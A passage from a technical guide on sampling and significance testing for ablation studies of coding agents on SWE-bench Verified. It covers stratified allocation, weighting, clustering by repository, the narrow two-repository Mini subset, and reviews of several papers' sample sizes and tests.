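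*Equal allocation* of 100 tasks would give each repository about eight. The three smallest repositories have only 11 tasks in total, so the table includes all of those, plus nine from Pylint and ten from each of the other eight.

*Neyman allocation* minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed number of tasks. The number drawn from repository h is

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_i S_i,

so a repository gets more tasks if it is large or if its outcomes vary a lot. (Wright notes that Tschuprow had published the result in 1923.) If runs in some repositories cost more, Cochran's version also divides by the square root of the price, so a repository with runs four times as expensive gets half as many tasks.

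For an ablation, the outcome is the paired difference, and its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree. The last column assumes that the agents with and without the search tool disagree on 10% of Django's tasks and 30% of all others, or about 21% overall.

| Repository | Tasks | One fifth | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
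| Django | 231 | 46.2 | 45 | 10 | 33 |
| SymPy | 75 | 15.0 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 6.8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Astropy | 22 | 4.4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| xarray | 22 | 4.4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| pytest | 19 | 3.8 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Pylint | 10 | 2.0 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Requests | 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| seaborn | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
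| Flask | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The weighted estimate and its variance

After any of these draws, the estimate for the whole benchmark is the average of the repository averages, weighted by size:

estimate = Σ W_h ȳ_h, where W_h = N_h / N.

Here ȳ_h is the sample average in repository h, either of the scores or of the paired differences, and N is 500. The draws in different repositories are independent, so their variances add:

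variance = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h.

Cochran's full formula multiplies each term by 1 − n_h/N_h, the share of the repository left unsampled, because a repository whose tasks are all run has no task-sampling noise. This correction is appropriate for a claim about these 500 tasks, but it should apply only to the variation between tasks, because the result on a single task, such as Flask's only one, can still change from run to run.

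Under the assumed disagreement rates and without the correction, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points with proportional allocation, 4.5 with Neyman allocation and 5.9 with equal allocation. Equal allocation has the largest error because ten Django tasks represent 46% of the benchmark. 100 tasks allocated equally are about as informative as 61 allocated proportionally.

Neyman allocation gains little, even though Django's rate of disagreement is only a third of the others'. The method was designed for quantities that vary far more. For example, Cochran estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The variance among the 16 largest cities is nearly ten times that among the other 48. Stratifying reduces the standard error from about 2.4 million people to 1.4 million with proportional allocation, and to 1.0 million with 12 cities from each group. Pass-or-fail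 scores can't differ so much, since their standard deviation is 0.5 at a resolution rate of 50% and still 0.3 at 90%.

The team also has to know the spreads before it draws the sample. *DARE* (2026) reports that 125 agent configurations have public results for all 500 tasks, and comparing two similar ones would give a rough rate of disagreement for each repository. But as Neyman warned, a wrong guess about the spreads can make the variance larger than under proportional allocation. He advised sampling in proportion to size in the general case, which is still the sensible default for an ablation on Verified.

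### What goes wrong without weights

Suppose an agent solves 70% of Django's tasks and 40% of the rest. Its resolution rate on the whole benchmark is 0.462 × 70 + 0.538 × 40, or 53.9%. Only ten of the 100 tasks in the equally allocated sample come from Django, so a plain average over the sample would be about 43%. Weighting each task by N_h/n_h, the number of benchmark tasks it represents, corrects this. The weight is 23.1 for a Django task and 1.1 for a Pylint task.

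Pairing doesn't remove the error. If the search tool adds nothing on Django and 10 points everywhere else, its average benefit on Verified is 5.4 points, but the plain average of the paired differences in this sample would be about 9. McNemar's test has the same problem, because it counts every discordant task equally. After an unequal draw, the team should report the weighted difference and its standard error. In the proportional sample the weights are nearly equal, so the plain average is off by less than a point in this example.

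Weights can also correct a random sample drawn without regard to repository, a method called *post-stratification*. If such a sample happens to contain 55 Django tasks, the agent's expected score is 56.5% and the tool's expected benefit is 4.5 points. Averaging within each repository and weighting the averages by the known W_h returns these expected values to the benchmark's 53.9% and 5.4 points.

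Post-stratification adds some noise, because the number of tasks in each repository is now random and may be very small. If the spreads within the groups are similar, post-stratifying a sample of 100 into 12 groups increases the variance by about 11% relative to a proportional draw, and by about 1% with two groups. A repository that the draw missed has no average to weight, so the team has to merge it with another anyway. Two groups, Django and everything else, are about as many as a sample of 100 tasks allows. The team should also fix the groups before looking at the results, since it could otherwise choose the grouping that makes its component look best.

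### Why stratifying adds little to a paired comparison

Let D be the paired difference on a task, δ_h its average in repository h, and δ its average over the benchmark. The variance of D has one part from differences within repositories and another from differences between them:

Var(D) = Σ W_h S_h² + Σ W_h (δ_h − δ)².

A plain random sample of n tasks has both parts in its variance, each divided by n. (This ignores small corrections for the finite benchmark.) Under proportional allocation n_h is nW_h, and putting this into the stratified formula gives

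Σ W_h² S_h² / (n W_h) = (1/n) Σ W_h S_h².

Stratifying leaves only the first part, so the gain is exactly the second part. For an ablation, δ_h is the benefit of the component in repository h, not the resolution rate there. If the search tool adds 5 points in every repository, all the δ_h are equal and stratifying gains nothing. This is true even if the agent solves 90% of the tasks in one repository and 10% in another, because pairing has already removed that difference.

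Suppose the repositories fall into two groups of 250 tasks each. Without the search tool, the agent solves 70% of the tasks in the first group and 40% in the second. The tool adds 0 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, and 20% of all tasks are discordant.

| | Score without the tool | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the two groups | 70% and 40% | 0 and 10 points |
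| Overall average | 55% | 5 points |
| Total variance | 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 | 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975 |
| Variance between groups | 0.15² = 0.0225 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Share that stratifying removes | 9.1% | 1.3% |

With 100 tasks, stratifying lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.44 to 4.42 points, about as much as adding one more task would. Stratifying would reduce the variance by 10% only if the tool raised the score by 14 points in one group and lowered it by 14 in the other. Very few components behave like that, and a team that suspected one did would want to run a separate experiment on each group rather than average the two.

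Textbook examples can make such small gains look like losses. *Stratified Samples* (2012), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, describes three urns of 100 balls each, in which 10%, 20% and 30% are yellow. Drawing ten balls from each urn gives an exact variance of 0.00465, which is 3.5% lower than the 0.00482 for a plain draw of 30. The notes instead give 0.00511 and 0.00497, and conclude that stratifying did slightly worse, because they put the true proportions into a formula meant for sample proportions, which divides by 9 within each urn and by 29 for the plain draw.

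### Reasons to stratify anyway

Besides improving precision, stratifying makes the agent's resolution rate easier to compare with published scores, and it requires no extra runs. Readers will make that comparison whatever the purpose of the ablation, and the rate depends on the mix of repositories. Fixed quotas prevent an imbalance in that mix. Without them, using the 70% and 40% rates of the earlier example, drawing nine too many Django tasks would raise the expected score by 2.7 points.

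Stratifying by repository also ensures that the sample includes tasks from all 12. Each repository has its own layout, dependencies and way of running tests, so a new tool may crash in one of them for reasons unrelated to the bug being fixed. If a tool fails on every Pylint task, a sample without Pylint will miss the problem. Even with all 12 repositories included, the result may not hold for others. Generalizing to other repositories requires treating these 12 as a sample, with each repository as a cluster.

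Covering every repository matters most when people read the runs. *EviACT* (2026), which presents an agent for program repair, stratified by repository to select 50 failed runs and 25 successful patches from each benchmark for manual analysis. Each repository received at least one place where possible, and the rest were allocated roughly by size. For its component ablation, the study ran every configuration on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Sampling for manual analysis and using all the tasks for the ablation is a good approach, but the guaranteed places take up much of a sample of 25. If successes on Verified were distributed across repositories like its tasks, the guaranteed places would account for 12 of the 25, and Django would get about seven places in total, or 28% of the sample instead of 46%, so percentages from such a sample need weights too.

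### Strata by difficulty

Each task in Verified also has a difficulty label, a human estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need. Zhao and colleagues count 194 tasks under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 over four hours. If the last two groups are merged, a proportional sample of 100 has 39, 52 and 9 tasks. Difficulty is easier to stratify by than repository because no group's share is less than one task.

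Difficulty should also predict the score better. If an agent solves 80%, 55% and 25% of the tasks in the three tiers, stratifying by difficulty removes about 12% of the variance of its resolution rate. But in a paired comparison of a tool that adds 10 points in the middle tier and nothing in the other two, stratifying again removes only about 1% of the variance of the difference.

A better reason to stratify by difficulty is that two versions of an agent probably disagree more often in some tiers than in others. They rarely differ on tasks that both nearly always solve or nearly always fail, so Neyman allocation would take fewer tasks from a tier made up of these. The human difficulty labels are only a rough guide to which tasks these are, since a task that takes an engineer an hour may not be hard for a model, and some researchers select by past pass rates instead. Stratifying by both repository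 and difficulty, as Zhao and colleagues did for part of their sample, creates up to 36 combinations even with three tiers, or an average of fewer than three tasks per combination in a sample of 100.

Researchers who stratify by difficulty often take equal numbers of tasks from each tier. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) began with 30 Verified tasks split evenly over three tiers, so tasks of more than an hour made up a third of the sample but only 9% of the benchmark. An even split is reasonable for studying where verification helps, but the average then describes a much harder benchmark than Verified. The paper also adjusted the list after running the baseline, to include tasks with room for improvement and tasks that the baseline solved consistently. If the same baseline runs are then used in the comparison, a task that the baseline failed by bad luck will look like a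 gain for the new harness. Fresh baseline runs on the final list would avoid this.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) uses the smallest possible equal allocation, with one task from each combination of repository and difficulty. The study tests whether agents still succeed after the code has changed in form but not in behaviour. It used only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, which makes sense for measuring how much performance drops. But one task per combination is too few to estimate the spread within each combination, and a large group of Django tasks gets the same weight as a combination with only one task.

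### REAgent's 100 tasks from each benchmark

Some papers say that their sample covers every repository, but not how many tasks came from each. In *REAgent*, Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) present an agent that turns an issue into a structured specification, writes a fix, checks it with its own tests and revises the specification if they fail. To save money and time, they sampled 100 tasks each from Lite, Verified and Pro, and ensured that the Lite and Verified samples covered every repository. If Flask and seaborn received one task each and the rest followed the benchmark's proportions, the plain average is a fine estimate of the rate on Verified. If the team instead took similar numbers from each repository, the average could be several points off, and readers can't calculate the weights to correct it because the paper doesn't give the number of tasks per repository.

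This matters less for the ablation because every version attempted the same tasks. Each of the four reduced versions replaces or removes one component. The table shows the percentage of the 100 Verified tasks that each version solved.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 46 | 32 |
| Simple test feedback instead of guided revision | 44 | 30 |
| No fixed template for the specification | 40 | 29 |
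| A model's opinion instead of tests | 34 | 26 |
| Keyword search instead of exploring the code | 31 | 25 |

The 15-point loss from keyword search with DeepSeek-V3.2 would be significant even if about 40 of the 100 tasks were discordant. The 2-point loss from simpler revision can't be significant in this sample. If only two tasks were discordant and both favoured the full agent, the exact p-value would be 0.5, and more discordant tasks would make it larger.

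Kuang and colleagues nevertheless report p-values below 0.00025 against every version, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size. Two models, three benchmarks and two measures (the share of tasks solved and the share of patches that apply cleanly) give 12 pairs of percentages per version. They seem to have run the test on these pairs, because the one-sided p-value is 1/4,096, or 0.000244, when all 12 favour the full agent. If so, the test treats the 12 averages as independent, although the two measures come from the same runs, and it doesn't account for the number of tasks in each average.

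There is still some evidence for the guided revision. The full agent resolves two or three more tasks in each of the six comparisons. If each direction were equally likely, the one-sided probability of it leading in all six would be 1/64. Its total lead is 14 tasks over 600 pairs of runs, or 2.3 percentage points. With 20% of tasks discordant, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so the guided revision may well help, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

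Other samples are deliberately unrepresentative. *PG-SFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, combines 50 random tasks from Lite, described as not stratified by repository, with 39 screened for difficulty to separate the study's two base models more clearly. The screening used outside evaluation results and no model from the study. The paper warns that scores on the combined set aren't comparable with the leaderboard.

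### Can anyone read a result from three to ten tasks?

In a table of a stratified sample's results by repository, most rows will contain very little information. If an agent solves two of a repository's three sampled tasks, the 95% interval for its resolution rate runs from 21% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). If it solves five of ten, the interval is 24% to 76%.

Comparisons between two versions are no better. The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant tasks to give a significant result, and if there are only six, all must favor the same version. Three tasks are therefore too few. With ten tasks and a 20% rate of disagreement, fewer than one sample in 100 contains six or more discordant tasks. At the same rate, even the 45 Django tasks in the proportional sample can detect only a difference of about 19 percentage points.

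Large apparent effects will turn up by chance. Suppose the search tool neither helps nor hurts on average, and the team runs the equal allocation, with ten tasks from each of eight repositories. If 20% of tasks are discordant, the probability that at least one repository shows a gain or loss of 30 percentage points or more is about 45%. The team could easily conclude that search helps in Sphinx and hurts in Astropy, and the next set of runs would contradict that conclusion.

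A team with good reason to expect different effects should choose one contrast in advance, such as Django against everything else. Even then, with 46 Django tasks, 54 others and the same rate of disagreement, the design can detect only a large difference, about 25 points or more, between the tool's benefit on Django and its benefit elsewhere.

The rows are more useful for finding faults. If an agent solves 60% of tasks elsewhere but none of seven from Matplotlib, the probability of failing all seven at a 60% success rate is 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%. Matplotlib's bugs may simply be harder, but a broken test environment or a tool that can't read the repository is also a plausible cause. The logs of the seven runs are usually enough to identify the cause.

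## SWE-bench Verified Mini: fifty tasks from two repositories

Many teams use SWE-bench Verified Mini, a ready-made list of 50 tasks that different papers can share, instead of drawing their own sample from Verified. All 50 tasks come from two of Verified's 12 repositories, Django and Sphinx, so an ablation on Mini doesn't show whether the component being tested helps on other repositories.

### Random, curated or carefully selected

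Sources disagree about how the fifty tasks were chosen. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* calls them a random subset and mentions 12 repositories, a figure that applies only to the full benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also call the subset random in their paper on the leaderboard, and cite a dataset by Marius Hobbhahn as the source. *COMPAS* calls the list "curated", and EvalScope's documentation page *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* describes it as "carefully selected".

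SWE-bench Verified Mini consists of 25 Django tasks and 25 Sphinx tasks. *SWE-Replay* (2026), which presents a way for agents to resume from the middle of earlier attempts, lists all 50 task identifiers. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) gives the same counts. A simple random sample of 50 tasks from Verified would come entirely from these two repositories about once in 90 trillion draws.

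The Django half doesn't look like a random draw from the Django tasks either. Each identifier ends with the number of the pull request that fixed the bug, and 24 of the 25 numbers lie between 11790 and 12774. For comparison, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses 100 Verified tasks, 80 of them drawn at random. The Django numbers in that sample run from 9296 to 16877, and the sample also includes tasks from Astropy, scikit-learn and SymPy.

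Mini probably uses only two repositories to save storage. According to *SWE-Replay*, it needs 5 GB of disk space, while the full benchmark needs 130 GB. A tenth of the tasks would need 13 GB if they were average in size. A random tenth would probably need more, because tasks from neighbouring versions of one project can share parts of their test environments, and a random sample would include fewer such tasks. Mini has roughly the same distribution of difficulty, test pass rates and agent performance as the full benchmark. But as with the Italian sample that Neyman criticised, a match on difficulty doesn't ensure that a search tool helps as much on these tasks as on the others.

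The leaderboard paper reports 27 evaluations on Mini, with 14 models and two harnesses. *COMPAS* also tests on Mini and cites five other papers in support of the choice. Some papers use task lists that are nearly the same as Mini's. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes an agent that rewrites its own code, uses the same 25 Django tasks, but its Sphinx tasks include at least two that Mini lacks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses that list. Yang and colleagues add 50 tasks from other repositories and call the resulting 100 "SWE-bench Mini". Two "Mini" scores may therefore come from different tasks, which can be checked by comparing the task identifiers.

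### The ten missing repositories

Django and Sphinx account for 275 of Verified's 500 tasks, and 84% of those 275 are Django tasks. Mini weights the two repositories equally. If the search tool adds 8 points on Django and 2 on Sphinx, its average benefit is 5 points on Mini but 7.0 over the 275 tasks.

The benefit on all of Verified is then 0.55 × 7.0 plus 0.45 times the benefit in the other ten repositories, which Mini doesn't measure. If that benefit is between −10 and 10 points, the total is between −0.6 and 8.4. Running the 50 tasks again would not narrow this range.

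A team can still argue that the tool should work similarly elsewhere, but must base that argument on what it knows about the tool and the code. The missing projects are rather different from Django and Sphinx, since 187 of the 225 missing tasks come from six packages for mathematics, data analysis, astronomy or plotting.

### Strata or clusters

The 12 repositories can be strata or clusters, depending on the claim. If the claim is about Verified, they are strata, because they are all the repositories of interest and the only sampling error comes from the choice of tasks within them. Mini is then a stratified sample with ten strata missing.

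If the claim is about Python projects in general, the repositories are clusters. Verified's 12 projects are a sample, and a benchmark built from 12 others might show a different benefit. The analysis has to allow for this variation between projects even if the team runs all 500 tasks.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues make a similar distinction for economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017). They argue that whether to cluster depends on how a study was designed, and criticise the usual justification, that outcomes within a group are correlated. In their framework, one reason to cluster is that whole groups receive the same treatment. In a paired ablation, both versions attempt every task, so that reason doesn't apply, and the reason to cluster by repository is wanting to generalise to other repositories.

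### The clustered standard error

Let D be the paired difference on a task and D̄ its average over all n tasks. For each repository c, add up the deviations D − D̄ of its tasks to get a total T_c. The formula in Miller for a paired, clustered standard error is then equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ T_c²).

Unrelated deviations within a repository mostly cancel, so the totals stay small. But if the tool helps on most Django tasks and hurts on most Sphinx tasks, the deviations within each repository add up and the standard error grows.

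For planning, it is easier to work with the correlation r between the paired differences on two tasks from the same repository. With m tasks per repository and a variance of V for each difference, the sum over one repository has variance mV + m(m − 1)rV, because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tasks adds a covariance of rV. Dividing by mV, the variance for unrelated tasks, gives the *design effect*:

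design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

With 25 tasks per repository and r = 0.05, the variance is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent tasks. Mini's 50 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

The product rV is also the variance of the true benefit across repositories, which makes r easier to guess. The table is based on the assumption that 20% of tasks are discordant, which makes V about 0.20.

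| r | Typical spread of the benefit between repositories | Design effect with m = 25 | Standard error with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 6.3 points |
| 0.001 | 1.4 points | 1.02 | 6.4 points |
| 0.01 | 4.5 points | 1.24 | 7.0 points |
| 0.05 | 10.0 points | 2.20 | 9.4 points |
| 0.15 | 17.3 points | 4.60 | 13.6 points |

With a correlation of 0.05, the benefit typically differs from the average by 10 points in either direction. That much variation is plausible for a new harness but rather high for a component that adds three points overall.

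### How large is the correlation?

An ablation is affected by correlation between effects rather than between scores. If both versions of an agent do well on Django and badly on Sphinx, the scores within each repository are correlated, but pairing removes that correlation. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for single models' scores on three benchmarks with related questions. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. The ratio of three is a useful warning about benchmark scores, but two Django bugs have less in common than two translations of one problem, and pairing removes part of what they share.

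There seems to be no published estimate of r for the effect of an agent component across repositories. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 within repositories, but these are for three measures of agent behaviour rather than for the difference between two agents.

A comparison of two versions of a harness gives a rough value for r. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a package that shortens old tool output as the context window fills and steps in when the agent repeats itself. On 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 11 repositories, with a small window, the package raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 72. The 95% interval for the gain is 10.9 points wide when Lewis resamples whole repositories, and would be about 8.6 points wide if the tasks were independent. The ratio of these widths implies a design effect of 1.6 and an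 r of about 0.02. But in the same comparison on 169 Verified tasks, the repository interval was 10.5 points wide and the task interval 13.0, which would imply a negative r. With 11 repositories, neither value of r is reliable.

Kotawala directly estimated the correlation of paired differences within subjects, using MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters. Over the nine pairs of neighbouring models, the median was 0.001 and the maximum 0.036. Even these small correlations matter when clusters are large. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.036 gives a design effect of 31.5, which raises the number of questions needed to separate the fourth and fifth models from 432 to 13,621. Accounting for clustering leaves this pair and the next pair unresolved, increasing the total from four to six of nine.

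The number of unresolved pairs depends on how the questions are clustered. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, grouping questions by difficulty left all nine, and random groups left the original four. The correction applies to claims about subjects in general. If a claim covers only MMLU-Pro's own 14 subjects, those subjects are strata and four pairs remain unresolved.

### Two clusters, or twelve unequal ones

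The clustered formula is unreliable with only two repositories. Suppose the search tool gains a net five tasks out of 25 on Django and one out of 25 on Sphinx. The average gain is 12 points, the totals T_c are 2 and −2, and the standard error is √8/50, or 5.7 points. If the tool had gained three tasks in each repository, the average gain would still be 12 points, but both totals and the standard error would be zero. Two repositories can easily show the same gain by chance, and the formula would then imply that there is no uncertainty about the gain on other projects.

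The usual small-sample correction raises the standard error from 5.7 points to 8.0. It also replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7, because two clusters give only one independent comparison. The interval becomes 12 ± 102 points, which includes almost every possible result.

Twelve repositories are better, but still few. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for economists, cites a rule of thumb that 42 clusters are enough and says that as few as 20 may do if they are equal in size. Unequal sizes reduce the effective number, which a simple formula approximates:

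effective number = 1 / Σ (share of tasks in repository c)².

Verified has an effective number of 3.9 repositories, compared with 12 if its twelve repositories were equal in size. This is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.258 and comes mostly from Django. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) shows that conventional clustered standard errors can fail even in very large samples when one cluster remains a sizeable share of the data, and Django makes up 46% of Verified. The method also assumes that clusters are independent, which may not hold here because some repositories depend on others. For example, seaborn is built on Matplotlib.

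When repositories have different numbers of tasks, m in the design effect is the sum of the squared task counts divided by n. For the full benchmark, m is 129. If r is 0.05, the design effect is 7.4, and Verified's 500 tasks give as much information about other projects as about 67 independent tasks would. Mini's 50 tasks are equivalent to about 23, so the full benchmark takes ten times as many runs but gives only about three times as much information.

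A proportional sample of 100 tasks estimates Verified's average more precisely, but an equal allocation is better for estimating performance on projects in general. For that purpose, at the same r, the proportional sample is equivalent to about 46 independent tasks, while the equal sample, with an effective number of 10.5 repositories, is equivalent to 70. The plain average over the equal sample is then a reasonable estimate, because there is no reason to think that 46% of all bugs resemble Django's.

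### Leaving out repositories and flipping signs

A leave-one-repository-out check needs no estimate of r. The team recalculates the average difference 12 times, leaving out a different repository each time. For the tool that adds nothing on Django and 10 points elsewhere, the average of 5.4 points falls to 4.9 without Sphinx and rises to 10 without Django, which shows that Django behaves differently. Kotawala left out each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects in turn and found six unresolved pairs in 11 cases and five in the other three. The check can show that a result depends on one project, but a result that is stable across 12 projects may not hold for a thirteenth. On Mini, the check only splits the data into two experiments of 25 tasks, each of which can detect differences of about 25 points or more.

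If the component makes no difference on average, a repository's total paired difference is about as likely to be positive as negative. The sign-flipping test therefore reverses the signs of whole repositories in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one. *Randomization Inference* (2024) sets out the theory, under which such tests are approximately valid even with few clusters if the estimates are roughly symmetric around zero when there is no effect.

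Two repositories have only four combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4, or 0.5. Three repositories give 0.25, and at least six are needed for significance at the 5% level, since they give 2/64, or 0.031. Twelve can give 0.0005, although Django's large total still dominates the sum. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) derives a related condition for regressions, in which the test becomes reliable as the sum of squared shares approaches zero, and squaring and adding each repository's share of the tasks in Verified gives 0.258.

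Lewis used a simpler version that counts only the direction of change in each repository. On Verified, 34 tasks were solved only with the package and 5 only with the control, which gives a p-value below 0.0001. Six repositories improved, five tied and none got worse. The sign test on these gives a p-value of 0.031, or 0.0625 after Lewis's correction for six tests. On Pro, all 11 repositories improved, and the corrected p-value is 0.006. The evidence that the package helps on the tested tasks is very strong for both benchmarks, but only the Pro result also passes the stricter repository-level test of whether it helps on projects in general.

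### What a narrow subset is good for

A pass over Mini costs about a tenth as much as a pass over all of Verified. Because many papers use the same 50 tasks, a team can also pair its results with published ones task by task, if the per-task results are public.

The team can also use Mini to validly answer a narrower question, whether a component helps on these Django and Sphinx issues. With the two repositories treated as strata, the ordinary paired test can detect a difference of about 18 percentage points when the two configurations have different outcomes on 20% of tasks. Smaller differences are weak evidence of an effect. The ablations in *SWE-Replay* appear to use Mini, since every score is a multiple of 2%. The method and its variants solve between 56% and 60% of tasks, so if the ablations do use Mini, the results differ by at most two tasks, which is too few to choose one variant over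 another.

Adding tasks from new repositories is often a better use of money than adding more from the same two. The 100 tasks of Yang and colleagues include a total of 50 from six other repositories (scikit-learn, Matplotlib, xarray, SymPy, seaborn and Astropy). These raise the effective number of repositories from 2 to 5.7, which is higher than for all 500 tasks of Verified, and lower the smallest possible p-value in a sign-flipping test from 0.5 to 0.008.

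Running every available task doesn't solve the problem if the benchmark covers few repositories. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran all 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set, which come from only three repositories: 96 from Ansible, 91 from Open Library and 79 from qutebrowser. They acknowledge that this is closer to three codebases than to 266 independent draws. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 52.3% (exact McNemar p = 0.029).

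The same study also tested both models on bugs from 2026 repositories, and GPT-5.2 led by 60.6% to 48.5% across 99 valid comparisons. If the models' results differed on a quarter of those tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. It may be due to differences between the projects or to memorised solutions to the older benchmark tasks. A p-value calculated from the 266 tasks alone doesn't account for either possibility.

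## SWE-agent: removing one component at a time

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues used the same ablation design in *SWE-agent* (2024), two years before REAgent. They built a full agent, removed or replaced one part at a time, and ran every version on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo, and its harness added commands designed for a language model to an ordinary Linux shell. The paper calls these commands an agent-computer interface.

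An `edit` command replaces a range of lines, and a linter (a program that checks for syntax errors) rejects any edit that would break the file. Search commands return a short summary of the matches. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. The harness keeps the last five outputs in full and shortens each older one to a single line. It starts every run with a demonstration, a complete example of a solved task.

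| Part | Version | Resolution rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Full agent | 18.0% | 54 |
| Editor | No linter | 15.0% | 45 |
| Editor | No `edit` command | 10.3% | 31 |
| Search | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% | 36 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | 47 |
| File viewer | 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% | 38 |
| Context | Full history | 15.0% | 45 |
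| Context | No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 |

Each run had a spending limit of $4, so the 2,400 runs of the eight variants cost at most $9,600. When the search tool showed matches one at a time, the agent tended to look through all of them, sometimes until it reached the spending limit or ran out of context. Part of that variant's 6-point loss is therefore due to the spending limit, and might shrink under a higher one.

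### What a removal measures

Removing a component shows how much it contributes when the agent keeps everything else, including any substitutes. Without the search commands, the agent can still use the shell's `grep` and `find`, so the loss of 2.3 points reflects the advantage of special search commands over standard ones and is a poor measure of the value of searching. Replacing a component can also do more harm than removing it, as happened with the one-at-a-time search.

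The effect of adding a component to a bare agent can differ widely from the effect of removing it from the full agent. Suppose an agent has two search tools, either of which finds the right file. Removing one doesn't lower the score, though adding either to an agent with neither might raise it by ten points. When components depend on each other, adding one can have less effect than removing it. For example, a linter that checks the `edit` command's changes is useless in an agent without that command.

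The losses from removing SWE-agent's components one at a time can't be added as if each component contributed independently. Without the `edit` command, the agent solves 23 fewer tasks. The drop is 7 without the search commands, 16 without the 100-line window, 9 without the shortened history and 5 without the demonstration. These losses sum to 60, more than the 54 tasks the full agent solves, yet a shell-only agent with none of these components solved 22. Many tasks probably need several of the components at once, so the same task counts as a loss in several ablations.

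The demonstration is the only component that the paper both removed from the full agent and added to the shell-only agent. The full agent solved 5 fewer tasks without it, and the shell-only agent solved 11 more with it (33 instead of 22). Each version was run only once, so the difference between 5 and 11 could easily be chance. But the demonstration affects the paper's best-known result, a gain of 10.7 points over the shell-only agent, because only the full agent had a demonstration in that comparison. The gain is 7.0 points if both agents have one and 9.0 if neither does.

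### Adding perfect information to a simple agent

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, started from a minimal version of SWE-agent, with a shell and a simple editor, and added information to its instructions. They tested five kinds, all extracted from the benchmark's own answers:

- the tests that reproduce the bug
- the existing tests that must keep passing (regression tests)
- the places in the code to edit
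- a trace of the function calls that lead to the bug (execution context)
- the functions that the correct repair uses

The study used a minimal agent because a more elaborate one might be better at using some kinds of information than others. The results are upper limits on how well tools could do if they had to find the same information themselves.

The reproducing tests helped most on every benchmark, and with all five kinds the agent solved at least 97% of tasks. However, the same tests grade the repair. Li and colleagues inspected 50 patches and found no cheating, but the tests supply details missing from the issue, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the flawed Verified task. An agent can't get those details from a test it writes from the issue alone.

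How much one kind of information helps depends heavily on what the agent already has. The table gives GPT-5's resolution rates on 220 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro when the agent has two kinds of information at a time.

| | With execution context | With reproducing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plus regression tests | 31.8% | 56.8% |
| Plus places to edit | 34.1% | 80.0% |

When an agent has the execution context, also knowing where to edit is worth 2 points more than knowing which old tests to preserve. When it has the reproducing tests instead, the difference is 23 points. For most of these tasks, the researchers recorded the execution context at the place to edit, so it already revealed the location. A study that added the five kinds of information in a single order would have credited the location with very different amounts depending on when it was added.

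Li and colleagues also had a stronger model find the information without access to the answers, then gave what it found to a weaker model. On 100 tasks from Verified, GPT-4o gained 26 points from reproduction tests, 14 from execution context, 12 from places to edit, 8 from the functions to use and 4 from regression tests. With 20% of tasks discordant, a sample of this size can detect a difference of about 12.5 points. The benefit of reproduction tests is therefore clear, but the sample is too small to rank execution context, places to edit and functions to use.

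### Nine tasks fewer, with and without the details

SWE-agent solved 54 tasks with the linter and 45 without it. How strongly this result favors the linter depends on how many tasks only one version solved. If the full agent solved every task that the version without the linter solved, plus nine more, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. If the full agent solved 30 tasks that the other version failed, and failed 21 that the other version solved, the totals are the same but the p-value is about 0.26.

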